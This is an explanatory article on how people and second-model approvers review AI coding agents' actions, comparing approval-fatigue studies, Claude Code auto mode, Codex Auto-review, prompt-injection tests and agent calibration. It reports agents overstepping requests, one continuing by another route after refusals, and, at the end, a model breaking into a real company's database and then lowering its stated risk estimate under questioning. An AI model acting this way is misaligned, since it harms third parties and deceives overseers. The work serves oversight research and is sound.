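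Participants used one of three systems. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed 8 of the actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. In the third, participants began by writing an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

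People who wrote rules stopped 39.6% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% for those who approved each action and 53.9% for those who had the model's help. After adjustment, the gap between writing rules and approving each action was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between writing rules and using the model-assisted system was smaller and no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

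The rules explain part of this. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15.

| Action beyond the user's request | Approved when asked about every action | Approved with a model's help | Approved under an "ask" rule |
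|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

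Yan can't say why people approved more under an "ask" rule. Participants who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts, so those who did may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 39.6% includes the actions that "never" rules blocked and is still the lowest of the three figures. Perhaps having written a rule made people feel they had already been careful. They reported feeling as much in control as everyone else.

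Choosing "ask" can also be reasonable. Several categories mixed necessary and unnecessary actions, so "never" would have blocked useful work. But every private-data action in the simulation was overreach, and 23 of the 35 participants, who didn't know in advance which actions would come up, still chose "ask" for that category.

The experiment was limited because no real money or data was at stake and the four categories were broad. Yan later added 19 participants to the rule-writing group without random assignment, although the result was similar without them. Some approvals were hardly mistakes, since a user who approves a call to the airport has authorised it. Developers who write rules for commands they know well might do better. Still, the result is a warning for any team whose permission settings are mainly "ask", because such a policy depends almost entirely on whoever answers the prompts.

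### Asking less often

The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often, and there are good practical reasons to do so. Sandboxing removed most prompts at Anthropic, largely without requiring anyone to trust the agent more. It is much less certain that people then read the remaining prompts more carefully.

| Study and system | Share of prompts that were harmful or out of bounds | Share of those that people refused |
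|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more harmless ones | 13.6% |
| Yan, every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Yan, actions referred by a model | 7 of 10 | 53.9% |

Comparing Anthropic's result with Yan's suggests that people catch more when bad requests are common. But the two studies differ in many other ways, including who took part (professional testers or members of the public) and what they reviewed (shell commands or plain descriptions), so the comparison proves little. Yan's own results don't support the idea, since removing eight harmless prompts from the day did not increase the share of bad actions that people blocked. A session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter, so removing harmless prompts might still help over a long working day.

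*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates approval prompts, assuming that each one makes the user more likely to approve the next. The best prompting policy depended on how strong this fatigue was assumed to be, and reducing the number of prompts helped only if the ones that mattered remained. In one scenario, an attacker split a payment into amounts small enough to need no approval. A limit on the total stopped the attack, which even an attentive user could not have caught because no prompt appeared.

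A team should therefore remove prompts that a sandbox makes unnecessary and replace others with firm rules. If the agent never needs to read the folder of login keys, it is better to block access than to ask for approval each time. The team can reasonably expect these changes to save time, but it is unproven that they make people more attentive.

### Asking at plans and irreversible steps

The remaining prompts should come where a person can judge usefully, such as at the start of the task, when the user knows what they want and the agent hasn't changed anything. Developers in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Confirming the goal and scope beforehand could prevent some misunderstandings of the task.

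However, an agent can depart from its plan, and a reviewer who relies on the plan may not notice. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done, and one reported looking only at the plan and not at the steps in between. Approval of a plan should therefore allow only the actions the plan names, and the harness should request approval for anything else. For example, approval of a plan to fix the login test could cover edits to auth.ts and runs of `npm test`, but not a new network destination.

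The other useful time to ask for approval is just before an action that nobody can undo. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests more carefully when these involve writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. So people want these prompts and believe they read them, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

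The difference may be that the dangerous command appeared in the middle of a series of ordinary prompts. A prompt for an irreversible step could look different, or require the user to type the name of the database. Studies of browser warnings have found that design strongly affects whether people heed them. None of the studies here tested such designs with an agent's commands, or tested whether people catch more when reviewing a plan or an irreversible step than they do at ordinary prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the final result, but that preference doesn't show that they would catch more errors that way.

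In the announcement that reported the 13.6%, Anthropic still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is reasonable if the person stops work, knows the system and can see the effects of the change, but it would be hard to defend if it meant approving one more prompt in a long session.

### Showing what the command will do

Most approval prompts show a command and leave the user to work out its effects. The best evidence for showing the effects comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In one of its scenarios, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks normal,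 so the user can't tell from the request that sending the file would break their condition.

The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four prompt designs. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The first design gave a short description of the action, and the second added exact details such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth gave the same facts as the third, plus a sentence connecting them, such as one explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

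| Prompt design | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts with the effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information cut the share of harmful requests that people approved by more than half. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. Stating the effect reduced the share by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so there may be no added benefit. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the stated effect.

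Reviewers also refused more harmless requests as they learned more, and took about twice as long. Answering 100 prompts a day at 33 seconds each takes 55 minutes. Few teams will accept a 33-second review for every routine command such as `npm test`, so detailed prompts are practical only when they are rare.

Half of the requests were harmful, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert, so the 24.2% may not hold for a developer who sees one dangerous command a month. The study also showed them only correct statements. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, the program that produces the statements detected 107 of 120 violations, reported that it lacked the evidence to judge 6, and missed 7. A confident summary of one of those 7 could make a reviewer less suspicious than no summary would. Wu, Wermke and colleagues propose testing in future work whether previews of effects lead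 to better approval decisions, which is still a hypothesis for developers approving shell commands.

A better prompt for a forced push could read like this invented example, which takes its facts from the dry run and the harness, and none of them from the agent's explanation:

- **You asked for:** "Fix the login bug."
- **Will run:** A forced push to the branch `release` on the company's server.
- **Will change:** Removes three commits that a colleague pushed this morning.
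- **Can you undo it?** Yes, while the server still has the old commit, whose number is shown here.
- **Unknown:** Whether the server deploys the branch automatically after a push.

The user's own words come first because the reviewer has to compare the effects with them. The line about undoing follows a recommendation from Salerno and colleagues, who found that practitioners consider whether an action can be reversed when they decide. The last line states any gap in the evidence because reviewers could easily overlook it otherwise. An effects report from a trial run could fill in some of these lines for local commands.

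### Letting approvals expire

A stored approval stays in force after the reason for it is gone. A user who allowed all Python commands for one afternoon's data check may still have that rule six months later, when the agent has credentials it didn't have before. Approvals could expire when the task ends or when the agent gains a new tool or credential. They should also expire if the approved script changes.

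None of these studies compares approvals that expire with permanent ones. The case for expiry rests on how quickly broad rules accumulate and on the finding that people often approve out of habit. But every expired approval brings back a prompt. If a harness makes users approve `npm test` again each morning, they may respond with a broader rule or turn the checks off. Expiry probably makes most sense for approvals that cover the network, credentials or whole programs, while an exact, harmless command in a sandbox can stay approved.

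Researchers disagree about what a harness should learn from repeated approvals. Yan suggests that it could detect a pattern and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline and shouldn't by itself count as a preference. The two positions are compatible if the user has to confirm the proposed rule, but people may click through that extra prompt like the others.

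Refusals, by contrast, often cover too little. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, one practitioner refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. A prompt could let the user choose between refusing only this command and refusing any way of achieving the same result, such as reading the password file. A harness can enforce the broader refusal only where it has a limit to apply, such as blocking all access to the file; otherwise the refusal is just another instruction in the conversation.

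## Using a second model to approve commands

A second language model that approves commands works the same way on the hundredth request as on the first. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both use one, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for them. The rates look low for routine work, but they depend heavily on how clearly the user has said what the agent may do.

### How auto mode decides

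Claude Code puts each tool call through a series of checks and stops at the first one that settles the matter. Anthropic documents the order:

1. **The user's own rules.** A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule prompts a person, and an allow rule lets the call run. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules but keeps narrow ones such as `Bash(npm test)`.
2. **Reads and project edits.** Claude Code allows these without review, apart from writes to a list of protected paths and the first read outside the project.
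3. **A fast filter.** Nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, goes to the approver, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default. It first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under instructions to lean towards blocking.
4. **A slower check.** If the filter flags the call, the model receives the same input again and reasons about it before deciding.

A separate program scans the output of each tool for planted instructions and, if it finds something suspicious, adds a warning before the agent reads the text. An attacker therefore has to get past the scan, redirect the agent, and produce a tool call that the approver accepts.

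The approver receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions (a file called CLAUDE.md) and the agent's earlier tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the output of tools, where planted instructions usually arrive. Anthropic accepts that this leaves the approver unable to verify some details. For example, if the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the approver can't check whether that name came from the cluster's job list or the agent made it up.

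The user can override only some of the approver's rules. By default, nothing the user types will clear a block on sending private data to an outside destination. The user can clear a block on a forced push by describing that exact action. Anthropic gives the example that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a forced push but "force-push this branch" does.

Auto mode would handle the commands from the earlier inspection examples in different ways. `npm test` runs immediately if the user has a rule allowing it. The approver blocks `git push --force` unless the user asked for it and named the branch. `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` is on a short list of deletions that Claude Code handles separately and, by default, never approves automatically. For `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, the approver can judge the script's contents if the agent wrote it during the session. If the script was already in the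 project, the approver has little more than the file name to judge by. This helps explain why auto mode did so badly on the YoloFS-Ext tasks, where the harm was inside existing tools.

The second step also leaves a gap. Auto mode's default rules forbid deleting or disabling a test that guards security behaviour, such as a login check. But if the agent in the auth.ts example weakens that test with its file-editing tool, the approver doesn't check the edit because it is inside the project, so the person who reviews the changes has to catch it.

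When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instructions replace the user's request, so the second agent's task can look authorised when it isn't. The approver therefore checks the task at the handover, each action during the work, and the whole history at the end. A problem found at the end only adds a warning to the report to the first agent.

### Refusals and unattended runs

When the approver blocks a call, it usually returns only the name of the rule to the agent as the reason. The user can open a list of blocked actions and let the agent retry one. Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to prompting a person. Approving the next prompt turns auto mode on again. Users can't change either threshold.

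These limits stop an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want, and they bring in a person when the approver is wrong about what the team trusts. By default, the approver treats every destination outside the project and its configured repositories as external, so it will block harmless uploads to a company's own storage and internal services if the company hasn't listed them.

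An unattended run has nobody to prompt. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run when the run reached the limit. Now it blocks the action and lets the agent keep working. A long job can therefore continue after a few mistaken blocks, but the limit no longer stops an agent that is looking for a way around them. A team that runs agents overnight should set its own stopping point. Claude Code can run a script whenever the approver refuses an action, and that script could alert someone or end the job.

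Unattended runs also start in manual mode unless someone chooses another mode. In manual mode, calls that would need approval fail unless an allow rule or the team's own program approves them. This is probably better for a build system that does the same few things every night, because the team can list those things in advance.

If the approving model doesn't return a usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes a similar product that shows a person the ordinary approval prompt when its model fails. Both are safer than running the command unreviewed, though Snowflake's approach depends on someone being there to answer the prompt.

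Auto mode began as an option and became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In current versions, it is the default on every plan. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode, and any administrator can switch auto mode off.

### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second Codex agent that decides only on requests that would otherwise go to a person, such as a command that needs to leave the sandbox. Anything the sandbox already permits runs without review. According to OpenAI, a person is still the default reviewer in Codex, and users have to choose Auto-review.

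| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Default for interactive use | On | Off |
| What it reviews | Most shell commands and network requests | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and other calls that need approval |
| What the approver receives | User's messages, standing instructions, tool calls | User's messages, tool calls, tool outputs and the agent's visible messages |
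| Can it look things up? | No, though Claude Code adds some facts, such as whether uncommitted work exists | Yes, with read-only checks, but it rarely does |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then a person decides | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, then the agent's turn ends |
| User's override | Can let the agent retry a blocked action | Can approve one retry, which the approver may still refuse |

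Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Most of the protection here comes from the sandbox, but an agent can still destroy uncommitted work inside it without the approver seeing the action.

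On invented test cases, Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. It missed 9.8% of injections when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, though the researchers thought most of those misses weren't serious.

OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks requests users would approve, but users' approvals are a poor guide to which requests were safe. Trębacz and colleagues write that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and that it shouldn't count as protection against a model that is hiding its intentions.

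### The March results

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions before releasing it. The false-block rate, the share of harmless actions that an approver blocks, came from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The miss rates came from 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False-block rate, real calls | Miss rate, overeager actions | Miss rate, synthetic leaks |
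|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 19 in 20 of the false blocks, but it also lets through dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic chose the setting with fewer false blocks. With a false-block rate of 8.5%, an agent making 250 calls would have about 21 harmless ones blocked, and most users would presumably turn the approver off. At 0.4%, about one would be blocked. A team that worries more about missing dangerous actions than about interruptions might prefer the filter's settings for a few dangerous commands.

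The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 5.7% is more precise (about 4% to 7%), but it comes from leaks invented for the test.

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a model to notice too.

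In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger (a forced push or a deletion) but treated something the user had said as permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), a request that doesn't mention rewriting history. Anthropic tried rewording the approver's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

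### Ten thousand calls, twenty of them dangerous

Suppose a team's agents make 10,000 tool calls in a month and 20 of them are dangerous overeager actions. The number 20 is invented, since nobody has published a reliable rate for ordinary work. Applying the March rates gives:

- **False blocks:** 0.4% of 9,980 harmless calls, or about 40.
- **Misses:** 17% of 20 dangerous calls, or 3 to 4. The interval of 9% to 30% gives anything from 2 to 6.
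- **Correct blocks:** the remaining 16 or 17.

Of the 10,000 calls, the approver blocks about 57, and seven in ten of those blocks are mistakes, even though it wrongly blocks only one harmless call in 250. Harmless calls are so much more common that this small share of them outnumbers the dangerous calls it catches. If only two of the 10,000 calls were dangerous, the approver would still wrongly block about 40 calls and correctly block fewer than two.

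A developer who reviews the blocked actions and finds that most of them were fine may start approving retries by habit, which brings back approval fatigue. Telling the approver model which repositories and services the team owns can reduce these false blocks.

The sum is rough because its two rates come from different sets of actions. Anthropic measured false blocks on ordinary work and misses on a small, selected group of incidents. A team with vaguer requests or more shared systems would probably see higher rates of both. Dangerous calls may also come in clusters, for example when one misunderstanding leads to a dozen deletions, so a month with no misses could be followed by a month with ten. The approver in the March tests was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer the default.

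### The August results

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic published four more comparisons. The first was the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, a rate that didn't fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that the tester had approved. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed, so having them check whatever it allowed would have stopped about one in twenty of its misses.

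Such obvious commands probably flatter auto mode as well as the testers, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless ones auto mode blocked.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the approver, and Apollo tested it again. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, though some of these were attacks Anthropic had already seen. The improvement extended to a set Apollo had kept back, where the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

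The third comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of manual ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database.

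That is the only result here from users' own projects, but nobody assigned users to a mode at random. People who chose auto mode before it was the default may have had different tasks or kept their agents further from production systems. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more trivial events under auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower even if the approver prevented no harm.

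Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access and no reviewer.

The zero is weaker evidence for auto mode than it first appears. Even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded on average, so the approver had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review faced far more attacks that would otherwise have worked, and it stopped about two thirds of them. The test also included only 72 different scenarios, so even if none of them works, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

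Willison (2026), a software developer who has long warned about prompt injection, would like to believe the result but wants more independent confirmation. He suggests testing with a malicious third-party package that contains its own instructions.

### When the request is ambiguous

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on a harder problem, in which the user's goal is clear but its limits aren't. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Each environment also contained similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone. The researchers checked every change the agent attempted against a list of permitted targets.

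Auto mode let through about four fifths of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets. Many of these were edits to files inside the project, which skip the approver. When the expected command was missing, the agent often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects instead, which had the same effect. The approver also approved about seven in ten of the out-of-scope actions it reviewed, and it blocked nearly a third of the permitted ones.

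Ji and colleagues say their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to fall on the boundary of what the user had authorised. They ran the test in the spring with an older approver. A newer study that reuses their tasks suggests that the approver's judgement is only part of the problem.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested recent versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three approvers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying that colleagues' files are off limits. An approver can't enforce limits it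 hasn't been told about, but it could ask about them, or block a deletion until it knows them.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request and had the approvers judge the same actions again. The added sentence stated whose items the agent could change, in which environment, and for which part of the software.

| | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
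|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which is unusual because a stricter approver normally has fewer misses but more false blocks. When the agents started the tasks afresh with the extra sentence, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Using a more capable model as the approver, without the sentence, did not bring a similar improvement in Codex or Qwen Code.

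Claude Code's rates are based on only 24 out-of-scope actions, and three runs on those actions with the original requests produced 13, 10 and 16 misses. The added sentences were also complete and correct because they came from the researchers' answer key, whereas a developer writing them will sometimes leave out an important limit.

Two kinds of error remained after the scope was clear. In a second procedure, run with several models, approvers that didn't receive tool outputs missed 60% of wrongly cancelled jobs, because a job number doesn't show who owns the job. Adding the outputs cut this to 4%. Anthropic withholds tool outputs to keep planted text away from its approver, which makes the approver harder to attack but somewhat less accurate on honest mistakes. The other error occurred in Codex, which rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. Yang and colleagues found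 that Codex approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it judged that the damage would be small or reversible.

For most teams, the easiest improvement is therefore to write more specific requests. "Delete my local branches for ticket 4812 and leave the server alone" gives the approver something to check commands against. Limits that always apply can go in CLAUDE.md, which the approver also reads, but any limit that must never be broken should be a deny rule.

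### Where a person should still decide

The case for replacing permission prompts with a second model is strong for routine commands, because the model doesn't have to be very accurate to beat a human reviewer who approves almost everything. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks. It told Anthropic that about one session in ten includes a refusal.

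Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. In March it wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who really does read every command. The advice makes sense because a 17% miss rate is tolerable when the worst result is a lost afternoon's work in a sandbox, but much less so when one miss can delete the customer database.

The difficulty is making the review careful. A team can write an ask rule so that certain commands always prompt a person, even in auto mode. But Claude Code stops at the first check that decides whether a command runs, so a command that a person approves under such a rule apparently doesn't also go to the approver model. If that person approves prompts as readily as the testers did, the rule lowers the chance of catching an obviously dangerous command from 89% to 14%. Ask rules also work by matching text,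 so a rule for `git push` doesn't catch `git -C shop push`.

Ask rules are best limited to a few commands that the reviewer will have the evidence and time to judge. If nobody can review a deployment that carefully, the team should leave it to the release system.

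## Why the agent's own confidence cannot authorise an action

An agent that reports being 99% sure is usually sure of something other than whether it has permission to act. A team might still use that confidence to save the time that review by a person or a second model takes, for example by instructing the agent to ask if it is unsure and otherwise go ahead.

### Three claims about one command

Take the forced push to the `release` branch that would remove three of a colleague's commits. An agent that proposes it could be making any of three claims:

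- "This command will work." This is a prediction about software. A dry run can test it, and the result soon shows whether the agent was right.
- "Its effects are acceptable." This depends on what the three commits contain and how much the colleague needs them.
- "I am allowed to run it." This depends on whether someone with authority over the branch has agreed.

An agent's confidence is at most evidence that its method will work, not that it is authorised to use it. The assistant that altered the Australian gym-booking system did get its user the class, so it would have been right to be highly confident that its method would work.

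An agent's prediction that the user would agree to an action is not the user's agreement, even when the prediction is well informed. An agent that is reasonably 95% sure the user would agree to a git push still has to ask, just as a neighbour who feels sure you would lend your car has to ask before taking it.

The agent may also lack the information to tell whether an action is authorised. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests agents on 142 tasks, each in an authorised and an unauthorised version. In 140 of them, the agent receives exactly the same text at the start of both versions. An agent that judged from that text alone would be equally confident in both versions, so it would be wrong in one of them. *SudoBench* (2026) includes similar pairs in which the request, the tool and the target stay the same and only the identity of the person asking changes.

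### Calibration

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated agent gives each of a set of commands a 90% chance of working, about nine in ten should work. Calibration is different from accuracy, since an agent that answers half of its questions correctly and reports 50% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated.

Strong models still often answer when they don't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

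A model that knows more can still guess often when it doesn't know the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a later version of the test. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67. That implies it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it failed to answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have rates of about 4% at some settings, so frequent guessing is avoidable.

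These rates don't directly measure calibration, because a model could guess while admitting that it was guessing. They also concern facts rather than shell commands, where an agent can look before it acts, though agents often don't. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), the most common fault was acting without reading the files that the task depended on, or after misreading them. The rate of this fault reached 67.5% in file management tasks and 98.5% in tasks that involved the wider system, and the agents still appeared to complete their tasks. A supervisor can learn very little from an agent's confidence that a script is safe if the agent hasn't opened the script.

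### The cost of skipping review

Even a perfectly calibrated agent would rarely be sure enough to skip the review of a dangerous command. Skipping it pays only if:

chance of error × loss if wrong < cost of review

Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a migration will leave the customer database intact. Losing the database would cost $50,000, and a review costs $2. The expected loss without review is 1% of $50,000, or $500, which is 250 times the cost of the review. Skipping the review would save money on average only if the chance of error were below $2 ÷ $50,000, or 0.004%, so the agent would have to be more than 99.996% sure.

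| Loss if wrong | Confidence needed to skip a $2 review | Errors this allows |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 96% | 1 in 25 |
| $1,000 | 99.8% | 1 in 500 |
| $50,000 | 99.996% | 1 in 25,000 |

A team could hardly ever verify that the error rate is below 1 in 25,000, because it would need about 75,000 comparable commands in a row without a failure to be 95% sure.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the review still prevents an average loss of $68, well above its $2 cost. At 99% confidence, however, the break-even loss is $200, so it isn't worth $2 to check a command whose worst result is ten minutes of repeated work in a sandbox.

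Small error rates also add up over a session. If each call succeeds 99% of the time, a session of 200 calls has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of finishing without a failure, and the average session has two failures. At 99.9% per call, the chance of no failures rises to about 82%. These figures assume that calls fail independently, but real errors tend to cluster. With clustering, more sessions have no failures, but in some, one misunderstanding ruins a dozen calls. Most failures will be trivial, such as a mistyped file name, but the agent's confidence in each call cannot be used to predict which failure will matter.

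The formula also leaves out who bears the loss. If skipping review saves the user $2 but loses a colleague a week's work, the formula may still favour skipping it, but that doesn't give the user the right to take the risk. Someone entitled to accept the risk must make that decision, and can do so in advance by writing an allow rule.

### Agents that guess the target

An agent's willingness to act is a rough measure of its confidence, and it responds surprisingly little to missing information. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting a stale branch or rolling back a release, based on documented incidents or known tool behaviour. (Ji also led the earlier test of auto mode on ambiguous requests.) They wrote 32 versions of each request, for a total of 2,208 prompts, varying how clearly they stated the action, how precisely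 they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. For each task, the environment and the correct action stayed the same.

The researchers ran five combinations of agent product and model with approval prompts switched off. The agents touched the wrong object or did more than necessary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs where they acted, depending on the combination. Across all runs, including those where the agent did nothing, the range was 27.0–46.3%.

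| | Target named exactly | Target most vague |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent acted | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Of those, correct and within scope | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Of those, wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |

With the vaguest targets, the agents were right about one time in twelve when they acted, yet they acted almost as often as they did with clearer targets. The potential damage made even less difference. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect shared or production systems. A person following the cost formula would have become more cautious as the possible loss grew.

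The test used smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, and newer ones may well do better. The scoring accepted only one action per task, so it may have penalised a few defensible choices. Because the study removed the approval step, its rates describe what agents attempt, not how many accidents a supervised team should expect.

In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) used 120 terminal tasks to test whether models can work out which permissions a whole task needs. The model received the task and a view of the computer, and had to list the files that the agent should be able to read, write or execute. People had reviewed the correct answers, and programs checked whether the task still worked under the proposed permissions and whether attacks succeeded.

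Leading models often left out permissions that the task required and, in the same answer, granted unnecessary or sensitive ones. Making the models stricter or more generous overall could not fix this. More reasoning didn't help either, because it made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, so that one kept granting too much and another too little. The consistency of a model's answers in this test therefore did not show that they were correct, though teams sometimes treat a repeated answer as reliable.

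Yan and colleagues split the job in two. The model first simulated the task and listed everything it might need, then examined each item for necessity and sensitivity. With this split, attacks succeeded less often with every model tested, and models that had been too strict completed up to 15.8% more tasks involving sensitive files.

### Models that explained away the evidence

The four break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September show how an agent's confidence can grow out of the task itself. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a piece of secret text, and their prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet access. (The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August. In that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had internet access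 by design.)

In the most serious of the four, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model described the internet as a simulation throughout.

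Anthropic later showed each tool output from the session, on its own, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only 1% of its actions. It could read the evidence correctly, but rarely did so during the task.

The model's stated probabilities were no better. When the researchers paused the session and asked how likely it was that the target belonged to a real third party, the model put the probability at 5%, which is a very high risk of error for an attack on a company's systems. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less, which would have satisfied a supervisor who required 98% confidence. Across many such exchanges, it withdrew its earlier admission 56% of the time and stopped or narrowed its actions 7% of the time.

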